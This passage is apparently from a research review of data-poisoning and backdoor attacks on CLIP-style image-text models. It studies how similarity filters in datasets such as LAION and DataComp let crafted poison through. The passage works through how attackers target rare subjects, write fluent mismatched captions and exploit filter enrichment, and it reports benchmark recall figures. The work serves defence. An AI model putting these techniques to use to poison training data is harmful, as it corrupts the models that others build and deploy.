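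This example is invented, not taken from Pareek and colleagues, but it adds rare subjects to their linear model. Let every embedding have length 1, and let λ be the strength of a true association in the table built from clean data. Common associations have a larger λ than rare ones.

Each poisoned pair combines two things. One is a common concept that its picture and text share, such as a harbour. The other is a false association between something in the picture and something in the text, such as a lighthouse and the word "windmill". The common concept has weight θ and the false association has weight 1 − θ. A scoring model that knows only the true associations gives the pair a score of

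θ · 1 + (1 − θ) · 0 = θ,

so a pair with very slightly more weight on the harbour passes a filter with cutoff θ.

If the attacker controls a share ε of the filtered data, the false association enters the table with strength ε(1 − θ). The rare true association has strength (1 − ε)λ. (The pairs also link "harbour" to "windmill" and "lighthouse" to "harbour", but the attacker can submit them in mirror-image versions so that these links cancel.) The model has room for only r associations, so the false one displaces the rare one when

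ε(1 − θ) > (1 − ε)λ.

The same inequality applies if the model has enough capacity for both. The lighthouse picture then scores higher with "windmill" than with "lighthouse" whenever the left side is larger.

| Weight on the common concept (θ) | Poison needed, λ = 0.01 | Poison needed, λ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no filter) | 1.0% | 1.0 per million |
| 0.28 | 1.4% | 1.4 per million |
| 0.384 | 1.6% | 1.6 per million |
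| 0.8 | 4.8% | 5.0 per million |

How much poison the attack needs depends mainly on how rare the subject is. With or without a filter, an attacker who controls one pair in ten thousand can overcome an association with strength one in a million, but not one with strength one in a hundred. A cutoff of 0.28, about what LAION used, raises the amount of poison needed by only 39%. A cutoff of 0.384, which only 1% of DataComp's pairs exceed, raises it by 62%.

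These figures probably understate the filter's benefit, because a perfect match scores 1 in the example, while a good match under CLIP scores about 0.35. If 0.35 stood for a perfect match and 0 for none, a pair would need a weight of 0.8 on the common concept to reach 0.28. In that case, shown in the last row of the table, the attacker needs five times as many poisoned pairs as without the filter, but that is still a tiny amount, at five pairs per million.

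Real encoders are also nonlinear and can generalize from other lighthouses, and an attacker cannot freely set these weights in real pictures. The example shows that a score threshold can fail to stop a small attack on a rare subject, but not how many pairs an attack on a real model would take.

### When filtering raises the poison's share

The amounts in the table are shares of the data after filtering, and the filter itself changes the attacker's share. Of N pairs, εS_pN are poisoned and survive, and (1 − ε)S_cN are clean and survive. The poisoned share after filtering is therefore εS_p / (εS_p + (1 − ε)S_c). Dividing by the original share ε gives the enrichment factor,

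E = S_p / (εS_p + (1 − ε)S_c).

*Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection* (Ren, Lou and colleagues, 2026) derives this identity for filters that choose training examples for language models. The identity is exact and applies to any filter, including one that compares images with texts.

The denominator is b, the share of all pairs that the filter keeps, so E = S_p / b for a top-share filter. The table applies this formula to the earlier example, in which 1,000 of a billion pairs are poisoned and the filter keeps 30%.

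| Poisoned pairs that survive | Number left | Share after filtering | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 3.33 per million | 3.33 |
| 50% | 500 | 1.67 per million | 1.67 |
| 30% | 300 | 1.00 per million | 1.00 |
| 5% | 50 | 0.17 per million | 0.17 |

Filtering never adds poisoned pairs, but it can raise their share of the data. In the second row, the filter removes half of the poisoned pairs, yet their share rises by two thirds because it removes 70% of everything else. The highest possible enrichment is 1/b, so a stricter filter can concentrate the poison that passes more. This limit is 3.33 for the filter here and 10 for one that keeps a tenth of its candidates, as LAION's did.

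Whether the count or the share matters more depends on how the model learns. If a trainer spends the same computing time on the filtered data as on the full pool, the model trains on each surviving pair 3.33 times as often. In the linear example only the shares count, and the outcome depends on how many clean pairs about the rare subject survive. Suppose all the poisoned pairs pass the filter. If the clean pairs about the subject survive at the average rate of 30%, the attacker needs 1.4 poisoned pairs per million after filtering, or 0.42 per million before it. That is less than the 1.0 per million needed without a filter, so the filter helps the attacker. If all the clean pairs about the subject survive, their share rises as much as the poison's, and the attacker needs 1.4 per million before filtering.

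Ren and colleagues also point out that the poison's average score poorly predicts how much of it survives. Suppose the cutoff is 0.28. If every poisoned pair scores 0.25, none survive. If half score 0.20 and half score 0.30, the average is the same but half survive. Because an attacker who controls little of the data hardly moves the cutoff, one can estimate the poison's survival rate, S_p, before training by measuring what fraction of known poisoned examples score above the cutoff computed from clean data. In their experiments, enrichment ranged from zero to several-fold depending on the filter and the kind of poison.

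### Many acceptable pairs can have a large joint effect

A similarity score describes one pair, but a model learns from all its pairs together, so a slight effect can become strong through repetition. Li and colleagues make this argument mathematically to motivate TraceGuard, a filter that looks for patterns across many pairs.

Let J measure how strongly a trained model shows the behaviour the attacker wants, and suppose the attack succeeds if poisoning raises J by at least κ. Li and colleagues group the poisoned pairs by the patterns they share, such as a printed mark or a false name, and write the total increase as

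ΔJ = R + ε · (I₁ + I₂ + … + I_m).

Here I₁ to I_m are the contributions of the m patterns, and R collects everything that a simple sum leaves out. If R is smaller in size than κ, it cannot make the attack succeed by itself. At least one pattern must then contribute

I ≥ (κ − |R|) / (εm).

The less poison the attacker has, the larger this contribution must be. The contribution depends on how many of the poisoned pairs carry the pattern and how strongly, on average, those pairs push the model towards the attacker's goal.

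Each training pair pushes the model's parameters in some direction, which its gradient describes. Consider one linear layer of the network. For pair i, let h_i be the layer's input and δ_i the gradient of the loss at its output. The average gradient ḡ of k pairs that share a pattern satisfies

‖ḡ‖² = (1/k²) Σ_i Σ_j ⟨h_i, h_j⟩⟨δ_i, δ_j⟩.

The sum runs over all combinations of two pairs. It is large when the pairs have similar representations in the network and also push its output in the same direction. For example, if 100 pairs each have a gradient of length 1, the gradients add up to length 100 when they all point in the same direction and length 10 when they are all at right angles to one another. If they point in opposite directions, they can cancel completely.

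A hundred windmill pictures with correct captions and the same printed mark could all have an image-caption similarity score of 0.31, and so could a hundred unrelated pictures with correct captions. A filter that uses only these scores treats the two groups alike, even though the marked pictures all teach the model to connect the mark with windmills, while the unrelated ones teach it a hundred different things.

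The score is somewhat related to how strongly a single pair influences the model. A blatantly mismatched pair usually has a high loss, so removing it eliminates a strong influence. If a filter could limit how much each pair contributes to the attacker's goal, the total contribution would be at most that limit times the number of pairs, provided that contributions add up. But a similarity filter measures how well the picture and text agree, whatever the attacker's goal.

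Li and colleagues assume that the contributions of individual pairs roughly add up. They take this idea from influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if a training example were removed, without retraining it. The standard method requires a loss that is a sum of separate terms, one per example. CLIP's loss can't be separated this way because each picture's term also depends on the other texts in its batch. *A Versatile Influence Function for Data Attribution with Non-Decomposable Loss* (Deng and Tang, 2024) extends the method to losses that don't separate, and Li and colleagues rely on this kind of extension.

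For simple models, adding up the influences of individual examples is a fairly good guide to the effect of removing them as a group. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) trained logistic regressions on five datasets and removed groups of related examples that made up between 0.25% and 25% of the data. They ranked 1,700 groups per dataset by predicted and actual effect, and the correlations between the two rankings were between 0.89 and 0.99. However, the sum usually underestimated a group's effect. If a dataset contains many similar examples, removing one changes little because the others make up for it, but removing them all may change a great deal. The close agreement does not hold in general, and Koh and colleagues construct cases in which it disappears.

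Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) note in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that influence estimates for neural networks often match the effect of retraining poorly, even when only one example is removed, though they can still help to find influential or mislabelled data. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) and *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) propose new measures of group influence because summing individual influences ignores interactions between examples. Poisoned pairs that repeat one pattern are likely to interact strongly, so R may not be small for them.

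If R is large, a successful attack might not contain a pattern with a strong combined push, so a defender who searches for such patterns could miss an attack that works through interactions. A large R would not make similarity scores more protective, because the filter scores each pair alone and an interaction depends on several pairs at once.

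## Large filtering studies in which nobody was attacking

The theory predicts that a similarity filter helps when captions are wrong by chance, and the largest experiments on web data support this. Since 2021, researchers have filtered pools of up to 50 billion pairs and trained hundreds of models on what remained. They judged each filter by how accurately those models classified ordinary test pictures, usually from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories. A targeted attack barely affects this measure, since misclassifying one of ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures lowers accuracy by only 0.002 percentage points.

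### From LAION to DataComp

LAION-400M appeared in 2021 with 413 million distinct pairs. Schuhmann and colleagues tested it only briefly, by training an image generator on 7.2 million of the pairs with a single consumer graphics card. LAION-5B followed in 2022, and the makers of Stable Diffusion trained their image generator on its English part, LAION-2B.

Gadre and colleagues compared CLIP models of the same size (ViT-L/14), trained with the same computing budget on different datasets. The model trained on LAION-400M reached 72.8% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. LAION-2B, which is nearly six times as large and was chosen by much the same rule, raised that to only 73.1%, while OpenAI's private dataset of 400 million image-text pairs gave 75.5%.

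DataComp (2023) is a benchmark for finding better filtering rules. All participants start from the same pool and train the same model for the same number of steps, so only the choice of image-text pairs differs. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for some of the rules that Gadre and colleagues tried on three pool sizes.

| Rule | Share kept | 128 million pairs | 1.28 billion | 12.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
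| No filter | 100% | 17.6% | 45.9% | 72.3% |
| LAION-2B's rule (English, score above 0.28) | about 10% | 23.0% | 55.3% | 75.5% |
| Top 30% by CLIP score | 30% | 27.3% | 57.8% | 76.4% |
| Top 30%, and picture resembles ImageNet's | about 11% | 29.7% | 63.1% | 79.2% |

Every rule beat the unfiltered pool, and the ranking was the same at all three sizes. Keeping a random subset of the pool never helped, so the gain comes from which pairs the filter removes. The last rule produced DataComp-1B, a dataset of 1.4 billion pairs that beat OpenAI's own data by 3.7 points, even though OpenAI's CLIP scored the pairs.

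Gadre and colleagues took one precaution against poisoning. They published a hash of every image, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, so that people who download the pool later can detect a swapped picture. This helps against an attacker who buys an expired domain after the dataset's release. It doesn't catch a picture that an attacker put online before the crawl, because the published hash was computed from that picture.

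The downloadable part of the pool is also shrinking. Its smallest version nominally has 12.8 million pairs, but *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) could download only 11.49 million, and *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) only 8.77 million. Newer DataComp results therefore don't always use quite the same data as older ones.

### Training a model to be the filter

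In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) tried to build a model for scoring training data, a job OpenAI did not train CLIP to do. They first used many existing CLIP models as filters and found that a model's ImageNet accuracy did not predict how good its selected dataset would be. One model whose accuracy was 30% lower than that of OpenAI's CLIP selected equally good data. The quality of the scoring model's training data mattered much more than its ImageNet accuracy.

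Fang and colleagues trained their best filter, usually called DFN, on 357 million pairs with human-checked captions, and then on three smaller curated datasets, including ImageNet. They kept the top 15% of the 12.8 billion pairs and trained a model that reached 81.4% on ImageNet, 2.2 points above DataComp-1B. After adding 30 billion more web pairs to the pool, they trained a larger model that reached 84.4%.

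The advantage was smaller across DataComp's 38 tasks, where the 81.4% model averaged 66.9%, against 66.3% for DataComp-1B. Some of the ImageNet gain came from tuning the filter on ImageNet. On the 1.28-billion-pair pool, this step raised ImageNet accuracy by 5.4 points but the average by only 1.0. A filter can favour the subjects it was tuned for, so its score on one benchmark is weak evidence of how well it handles rare subjects elsewhere.

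Fang and colleagues also contaminated the data used to train the filter. The experiment went as follows:

1. They took 10 million pairs from Conceptual 12M, a fairly clean public dataset.
2. They replaced a growing part of these with unfiltered pairs from Common Crawl, until only unfiltered pairs were left.
3. They trained a scoring model on each mixture and used it to filter the same pool of 128 million pairs.
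4. They trained a new model on each filtered dataset and measured its ImageNet accuracy.

As the share of unfiltered pairs grew, the scoring models' accuracy at classifying pictures fell steadily. Even a small share made them much worse at filtering, and the datasets they selected were then only slightly better than unfiltered data. A scoring model can therefore still classify pictures fairly well after it has lost most of its ability to filter training data.

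Fang and colleagues call the mixed pool "poisoned", but the pairs they added were ordinary web noise that nobody had designed. The damage was general, so a dataset builder would notice it as soon as the trained model did badly. An attacker would prefer a filter that works well on everything except the attacker's own pairs. The amounts also differ. An attacker who controlled one pair in ten thousand would have 1,000 of the 10 million, and replacing growing slices of the pool with random pairs cannot show what 1,000 chosen pairs would do.

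### The filters since 2025

Newer methods try to measure directly how much a pair helps a model learn. In Shechter and Carmon (2025), *Filter Like You Test*, a scoring model gives each pair in a batch a weight, and a second model takes one training step on the weighted batch. The second model then classifies labelled ImageNet pictures. The method uses these classification errors to calculate which weights should have been higher or lower, and adjusts the scoring model accordingly.

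On the 128-million-pair pool, this score alone gave 31.6% on ImageNet, less than DFN. Accuracy rose to 35.9% when Shechter and Carmon trained a small model to mix twelve scores, including this one, two from OpenAI's CLIP and two from their own reproduction of DFN. The largest weight, 0.80, went to the fine-tuned version of DFN, and the two plain CLIP scores got only 0.21 and 0.08, so plain similarity adds little once better scores are available.

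A change in sampling then brought the result to 40.1%, 1.9 points above the previous best on DataComp's leaderboard. Shechter and Carmon draw pairs at random in proportion to their learned usefulness, and lower a pair's chances each time it is drawn. Some pairs appear 56 times in the training data, whereas each kept pair appears five or six times under the usual rule of keeping the top 20%.

That repetition would matter a lot if poisoned pairs scored well. An attacker who controls one pair in a million has 128 pairs in this pool. If all of them reached the maximum of 56 repeats, they would make up about one in 18,000 of the examples the model trains on. This is a worst case, and Shechter and Carmon's experiments give no reason to think poisoned pairs would rank that high, but their method doesn't check why a pair is useful.

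One of the newest scores comes from Ki and Chung (2026), in *InfCLIP*. They sorted pairs by similarity and trained separate models on different tenths of the ranking. Tenths from the middle gave better models than the top tenth. They suggest that many of the highest-scoring pairs are trivial or redundant.

Their own score estimates how strongly a training pair affects the model's matching of chosen target examples. They calculate it from embeddings, without retraining, and it is higher for pairs that match well, resemble the targets and differ from other pairs. To test it, they removed the highest-ranked tenth of Conceptual Captions, which has about 3 million pairs, and trained again. The model trained on all the data had 16.4% accuracy on ImageNet.

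| Pairs removed | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| A random tenth | 15.0% |
| Top tenth by CLIP score | 14.9% |
| Top tenth by Ki and Chung's score | 9.2% |

Removing the best-matching tenth of pairs did barely more harm than removing a random tenth. Among pairs that already match fairly well, the similarity score therefore poorly predicts how much a pair influences the trained model. A defender can't assume that a pair with a middling score will have only a moderate effect.

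DFN is still the usual reference point, and several recent projects build on its output. *MobileCLIP2* (2025) replaced DataComp-1B with DFN's larger dataset and gained up to 1.4%. *HQ-CLIP* (2025) refines DFN's selection into 1.4 billion pairs, and *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) starts from DFN-filtered DataComp pairs. The classifier in *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) beats DFN on 19 of DataComp's test sets but does worse on those related to ImageNet.

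Researchers still use plain CLIP scores. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, the AI coding agent Claude Code designed filters by itself and revised them after seeing the benchmark results. The researchers compared its filters with the old rule of keeping the top 30% of the data by CLIP score.

### What the filters let through and what they throw out

Hong and colleagues applied the top-30% rule to DataComp's smallest pool and compared the pairs before and after filtering, because accuracy on a benchmark doesn't show which pairs a filter keeps. They used keyword searches, language detection and face-analysis software to guess who and what the pairs were about. These guesses are often wrong for individual pairs, but they can reveal large differences between groups.

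In a sample of 100,000 texts, 35.5% were in English, and 48% of those passed the filter. If 30% of all pairs pass, the rate for other languages is about 20%. Texts with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" passed less often than texts with other identity terms. Among pictures with a single face, the software counted 42% more men than women before filtering and 64% more afterwards. Hong and colleagues caution that some of these gaps may reflect better captions on some websites rather than CLIP's scoring.

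Uneven pass rates also change how much poison an attack needs. Suppose ten honest pairs show a certain lighthouse, and an attacker adds five poisoned pairs that all pass the filter. If the honest captions are in English and pass at the average rate, about five are left, and half of the remaining lighthouse pairs are poisoned. If the honest captions are in other languages, which the filter handles poorly, only about two are left, and the same five poisoned pairs make up roughly 70% of the total.

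The filters also let through material that dataset builders had tried to exclude. Gadre and colleagues ran separate detectors for sexual and abusive content before computing similarity scores, and discarded about 19% of the downloaded pairs. Hong and colleagues still found many images from sexually explicit websites in the data that passed both the detectors and the similarity filter.

Audits of LAION found similar problems. Abeba Birhane and co-authors reported hateful content, explicit images and racial slurs in both LAION-400M and LAION-2B, as Hong and colleagues recount. They also constructed examples in which the filter would accept a racist or misogynist description of a picture and reject a harmless one. David Thiel later identified thousands of images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, which led to the dataset's withdrawal in December 2023.

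The similarity score could have been working as intended, because it measures only how well a caption fits its picture, and an offensive caption can fit well. The survival of this material shows that harmful pairs can pass the filter without anyone having optimised them to do so. It does not tell us the survival rate of deliberate poison, since most of this material was presumably not put online to influence a model.

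Some pairs get high CLIP scores for reasons that have little to do with what the picture shows. Shechter and Carmon describe an earlier filter, T-MARS, that addresses one such case. Its designers noticed that pictures containing the words of their own caption score high but teach the model little. To get better training data, they built T-MARS to mask the text in the picture before scoring the pair.

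### The birthday cakes in Conceptual Captions

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) found an accidental backdoor in Conceptual Captions. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, they ranked the dataset's pictures with a detector that compares each one with its neighbours, then looked through the top of the list by hand. They found 798 pictures that looked much alike, all labelled "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon", which make up about 0.03% of the dataset.

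Huang and colleagues checked whether models had learned a shortcut from these pictures by searching for a pattern that would make a model match any picture with the cake caption. They pasted the patterns they found onto ImageNet test pictures. The attack success rate was 92.38% for their own model, trained on Conceptual Captions, and 98.92% for a publicly available OpenCLIP model trained on the larger Conceptual 12M.

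Huang and colleagues take this as confirmation of an unintentional backdoor, and the repeated pictures make that plausible. But optimised patterns can also fool models without a backdoor, so the success rates may overstate the backdoor's effect. An ordinary picture of a cake pasted onto a photograph would probably work less well.

The same inspection also found that some websites had replaced a deleted picture with a notice that the image was no longer available, while the dataset kept the old caption. A similarity filter should catch many of these pairs, because the caption no longer matches the image.

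The cakes are different because their caption is true. Each picture shows a birthday cake with number-shaped candles, as the text says, so each pair should get a good score. (The dataset dates from 2018, three years before CLIP, so its builders could not have used a CLIP score.) Since the pictures are nearly alike, their scores should be too, and the filter will tend to keep all 798 pairs or remove them all. Only the repetition is suspicious, and the score can't detect it because it is computed from one pair at a time.

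Fang and colleagues studied only filters that judge each pair separately, because this makes it easy to split billions of pairs among many machines. Detecting repetition requires comparing pairs, which takes more work. The usual removal of duplicates would not catch it either, because LAION and DataComp remove only pairs that repeat both the web address and the text. The same caption under 798 different addresses would remain. OpenAI did limit repetition when it collected CLIP's training data, but according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, it allowed up to 20,000 pairs per search term, far more than the cakes would have needed.

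Datasets like this one also help train filters. Fang and colleagues trained a version of their scoring model only on public data, including Conceptual Captions, and it selected slightly better training data than OpenAI's CLIP did. That comparison would look the same whether or not the scoring model had learned the cake shortcut.

### The test that these studies did not run

Gadre and colleagues, Fang and colleagues, and Shechter and Carmon planted no poisoned pairs in their pools. Their results are strong evidence that filtering raises average accuracy when mismatches are random. The researchers report no survival rate for pairs that an attacker designed to pass the filter.

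In *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) describe LAION and DataComp as open to poisoning because both take in huge amounts of unchecked web data. But their experiments test their own detector on 176,200 images. They do not run poisoned image-text pairs through a similarity filter with LAION's or DataComp's cutoff, so they don't measure how many would survive it either.

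The compute required is probably one reason such a test is missing at full scale. Training one model on DataComp's largest pool took 81 hours on 512 GPUs, or about 41,000 GPU-hours. Training 32 models, as Carlini and Terzis did for their attack on single pictures, would take about 1.3 million GPU-hours. The 128-million-pair pool needs only about 40 GPU-hours per model, so 32 models would take roughly 1,300. Counting how many poisoned pairs pass the filter takes even less compute, because it requires only computing their scores and comparing them with the published cutoffs.

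## Experiments with poisoned pairs that do not match

The first poisoning experiments on CLIP paired images with captions that described something else. A similarity filter should catch such pairs, and in small tests it catches most of them, often more than 95%. Whether the attack then fails depends on how many poisoned pairs remain and what they are about.

### How few pairs the first attacks needed

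For each targeted attack, Carlini and Terzis picked a photograph and a wrong category for it at random. Each poisoned pair combined that photograph with a different caption about the wrong category. The variety mattered because CLIP can fit a false pair by moving either the photograph's embedding or the caption's, and only moving the photograph's makes the model mislabel it. When one photograph appears with many captions, moving its embedding is the simpler way to fit them all.

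The attack succeeded 40% of the time with three poisoned pairs among 3 million, but 20% of the time with the same share of poisoned pairs, 15 among 15 million. A rate measured on 32 models has a standard error of 7 to 9 points, so much of that difference could be chance.

The backdoor pairs had different pictures, but every picture carried the same checkerboard patch, which covered less than 1% of it, and every caption was about one chosen category. With 300 of these pairs, or 0.01% of the dataset, the attack succeeded 50% of the time. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower accuracy on ordinary pictures.

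Carlini and Terzis then varied the size of the dataset. To save computing time, they measured how similar the embeddings of patched pictures became, which closely tracks the attack's success. 300 poisoned pairs worked about as well among 3 million pairs as among 50,000. With 75 poisoned pairs, the effect stayed strong up to about a million pairs and weakened beyond that. Within this range, the number of poisoned pairs mattered more than their share of the dataset. A filter that removed three quarters of the 300 poisoned pairs would leave 75, still enough for a strong effect in a dataset of half a million.

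They did not run their own pairs through a similarity filter, but they remarked that automatic cleaning of such datasets targets obvious noise and was never intended as a security measure.

### The first tests of a similarity filter

Yang, He and colleagues (2022) ran such a filter in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*. Their attack aimed to make image searches for sheep return aeroplanes. They fine-tuned a pretrained CLIP model on Flickr-PASCAL, a collection of about 161,000 image-caption pairs. In 125 of these pairs (0.08%), a picture of an aeroplane had a caption about sheep.

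To find the poisoned pairs, they scored the data with a different version of CLIP, using cosine distance (1 minus the similarity score). Clean pairs clustered around a distance of 0.75 and poisoned pairs around 0.85, or similarities of 0.25 and 0.15. They removed every pair with a distance above 0.80 and retrained the model. The table shows what 125 test captions about sheep then retrieved.

| Training data | An aeroplane in the first ten results | Average position of the first aeroplane |
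|---|---|---|
| Clean | 20.0% | 51.0 |
| Poisoned | 93.6% | 2.2 |
| Poisoned, then filtered | 1.6% | 49.6 |

After filtering, two of the 125 searches returned an aeroplane in the first ten results, fewer than with clean data. The average position was almost the same as with clean data, so the filter probably only undid the attack. Ordinary searches worked about as well as before. Yang and colleagues do not report how many poisoned or clean pairs the filter removed.

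They could also place the cutoff halfway between the two clusters because they knew which pairs were poisoned. For real use, they suggest labelling a random sample by hand to choose the cutoff. At 0.08% poison, a sample of 1,000 pairs contains fewer than one poisoned pair on average, so it would show how clean pairs score but not how poisoned ones do. Yang and colleagues themselves attribute the filter's success to the mismatch between the poisoned pictures and their texts.

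The filter also worked on web data. *Nightshade* (2023), a paper about attacks on image generators, reports a test on pairs from LAION in which the filter caught 89% of the mismatched poisoned pairs and removed 10% of the clean ones. Of the pairs it flagged, 91% were poisoned, which implies that poison made up about half of the test data. If only one pair in ten thousand were poisoned, the same filter would remove about 1,100 clean pairs for every poisoned one. Builders who already discard most of their pool can accept that loss, but 11% of the poison would still get through.

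### A benchmark of nineteen attacks

In September 2026, Li and colleagues published a much wider comparison as part of their work on TraceGuard. Of its 19 attack configurations, eight target models that match pictures with texts, nine target models that describe pictures or answer questions about them, and two target image-only models, for which the researchers added captions. The datasets contain between 512 and 591,753 examples, and five of the attacks use a subset of Conceptual Captions with about 100,000 pairs.

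One of the defences they compare is ordinary filtering by CLIP score. They name ViT-B/32 as the encoder for their own filter, but give neither the encoder nor the cutoff for this one. Most of the results fit a rule that drops the lowest-scoring 5% of each dataset. If so, they also reveal how much poison there was. When a filter removes 5% of all pairs, a share R of the poisoned pairs and a share F of the clean ones, the contamination fraction is

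ε = (0.05 − F) / (R − F).

The similarity filter removed more than 90% of the poison in six configurations. For these configurations, the formula gives contamination fractions between 0.2% and 1.5%, roughly 20 to 150 times a rate of one pair in ten thousand.

| Attack | Poisoned pairs removed | Clean pairs removed | Fall in attack success (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning | 100% | 4.8% | 100.0 |
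| MM-Poison | 99.7% | 4.7% | 18.7 |
| BadCLIP | 97.7% | 3.6% | 69.5 |
| Patch backdoor | 97.4% | 4.6% | 37.5 |
| VL-Trojan | 96.6% | 4.6% | 96.1 |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 93.7% | 4.1% | 46.1 |

Targeted poisoning and the patch backdoor are the two attacks by Carlini and Terzis, and MM-Poison is the attack by Yang and colleagues. BadCLIP is a backdoor with an optimised trigger, and VL-Trojan is a backdoor in a model that follows instructions about pictures. Filtering lowered these models' performance on ordinary tasks by at most 1.5 points and raised it by up to 3.8 points. In the other 13 configurations, the filter removed at most 26% of the poison.

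In the last column, success for MM-Poison means that a picture of the attacker's category appears among the first five search results. No defence lowered the success rate by more than 20.8 points, so a fall of 18.7 points is close to the best result.

The patch backdoor row provides very little evidence about protection. The attack success rate fell by 62.5 points with the detector by Huang and colleagues, which caught only 4.8% of the poisoned pairs, but by 37.5 points with TraceGuard, which caught all of them. Most of the changes reported for this attack are multiples of 12.5 points, as they would be if there were only eight test cases.

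The 97.7% recall for BadCLIP in the main comparison conflicts with another result in the same paper. To compare ways of telling poisoned pairs from clean ones, Li and colleagues set a CLIP-score threshold that flagged 5% of the clean pairs. It caught 2% of the poisoned pairs from a version of BadCLIP that succeeded 69.8% of the time. They do not explain the discrepancy, so the other five attacks are safer evidence of high recall on mismatched poison.

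Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, are less optimistic about CLIP scores in general. They study backdoors in Conceptual Captions with 0.5% poison and find that the scores of clean and poisoned pairs overlap substantially. They think only pairs with very high or very low scores can be classified with confidence. This conclusion depends partly on how one judges a filter. If 0.5% of 3 million pairs are poisoned and a filter performs as it did on the patch backdoor, it would remove about 14,600 of the 15,000 poisoned pairs, along with 136,000 clean ones. That filter is poor at telling the two apart, since it removes about nine clean pairs for each poisoned one, but it may be good enough for a dataset builder who only wants the poison gone.

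### When a few survivors keep the attack alive

ToxicTextCLIP had the lowest recall of the six, at 93.7%. Filtering lowered the attack's success rate by only 46 points, from about 93% to about 47%.

In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to write better captions for targeted attacks. An ordinary caption about the wrong category often mentions a background that does not suit that category, which weakens the false association. They therefore selected captions with fitting backgrounds and generated more like them. They attacked 24 pictures at once, with 35 texts for each, in a dataset of 1 million pairs. The attack worked on 23 of the pictures, compared with 15 when using Yang and colleagues' simpler captions.

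The poisoned captions also read well. Yao and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable to a language model. It averaged 409 for their captions and 755 for the original web captions, so a filter based only on the writing might rate the poisoned captions higher. But most of these pairs still have low similarity scores because the captions describe the wrong object.

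In the benchmark, about 1% of some 100,000 pairs were poisoned, so a filter with a recall of 93.7% misses roughly 60 poisoned pairs. If Li and colleagues kept 35 texts per picture, about two poisoned pairs remain for each target picture. Carlini and Terzis had some success with three poisoned pairs in a dataset 30 times as large. A high recall over the whole dataset can therefore leave enough poisoned pairs per picture for an attack to succeed.

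Li and colleagues tested this more directly with TraceGuard, which caught 91.3% of the ToxicTextCLIP pairs. They knew which pairs were poisoned, so they built several versions of the dataset and trained one model on each.

| Pairs removed | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 81.2% |
| Only the poisoned pairs that TraceGuard caught | 79.0% |
| All poisoned pairs | 1.6% |
| Random clean pairs | 94.4% |

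Removing nine tenths of the poison barely changed the attack's success rate, but removing all of it ended the attack. The smaller differences in the table may be noise. With no pairs removed, the attack succeeded 81.2% of the time in this experiment and 93.1% in the main comparison, so a gap of about ten points between two single runs is weak evidence of a real difference. This variation also makes it hard to tell why the similarity filter halved the attack's success at 93.7% recall while TraceGuard did not weaken it at 91.3%. The filters may have missed different pairs, or success may drop steeply around this number of remaining poisoned pairs.

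Using similarity during training has not stopped the attack either. Yao and colleagues' attack still succeeded 64% of the time against SafeCLIP, a training method that sets aside pairs with low embedding similarity.

### When the attack stops although most of the poison remains

The opposite happened with PoisonedEncoder. The similarity filter removed only 18.2% of the poison, but the attack success rate fell from 100% to 0%.

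Liu, Jia and Gong designed this attack for models that learn from pictures alone (*PoisonedEncoder*, 2022). These models learn to give similar embeddings to two random crops of the same picture. Each poisoned picture contains both the target and an example of the wrong category, so training on its crops makes their embeddings more similar. Li and colleagues later added class names as captions for the benchmark, but the attack does not depend on them.

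It is unclear why removing so little poison should help. By the formula above, poison made up about 9% of the dataset before filtering and between 7% and 8% afterwards. Another filter, VDC, uses a vision-language model to check whether picture and text agree. It removed 35.4% of the poison, almost twice as much, but the attack still succeeded every time.

The attack's success rate most likely fell to 0% because of how the benchmark measures success. Every success rate that Li and colleagues report for this attack is exactly 0% or 100%, which suggests a single target picture, or a few that always change together. If so, one borderline classification could move the result from 100% to 0%. The similarity filter may also have removed some pictures that were especially important to the attack. Repeating the experiment with many targets would help to separate these explanations, but for now the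 fall to 0% is weak evidence that the filter protects against this kind of attack.

### From 100,000 pairs to a billion

These datasets are small because training takes a lot of compute. Carlini and Terzis needed about 100 GPU-hours to train each model on 3 million pairs and 600 on 15 million, and their main backdoor experiment took some 10,000 in total. Training on a subset of 100,000 pairs takes far less. But in a subset that size, one pair in ten thousand is only ten pairs, and one in a million is less than a single pair, so the benchmark cannot test the smallest attacks.

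Small datasets also seem to make attacks easier. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) notes a higher success rate on 1 million pairs than Carlini and Terzis had on 3 million. Sixty leftover pairs might therefore do less harm among a billion than among 100,000. But an attacker who controls one in every million pairs of a billion-pair dataset starts with 1,000, and may aim them all at one obscure subject.

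Few of the experiments were repeated often enough to measure small effects. When Li and colleagues trained three models on the same unfiltered data, the standard deviation of the attack success rate ranged from 0 to 19 points, depending on the attack. Recall is more reliable than results from trained models, because measuring it only requires scoring the pairs.

Recall should also generalize better to tiny contamination fractions. So little poison barely changes the cutoff, so a mismatched pair is about as likely to pass whether it is one of ten or one of a thousand. However, the perfect recall on targeted poisoning was measured on only about 190 pairs. If those pairs were independent, a true survival rate of up to 1.6%, or 16 in every 1,000 poisoned pairs, would still be compatible with seeing no survivors.

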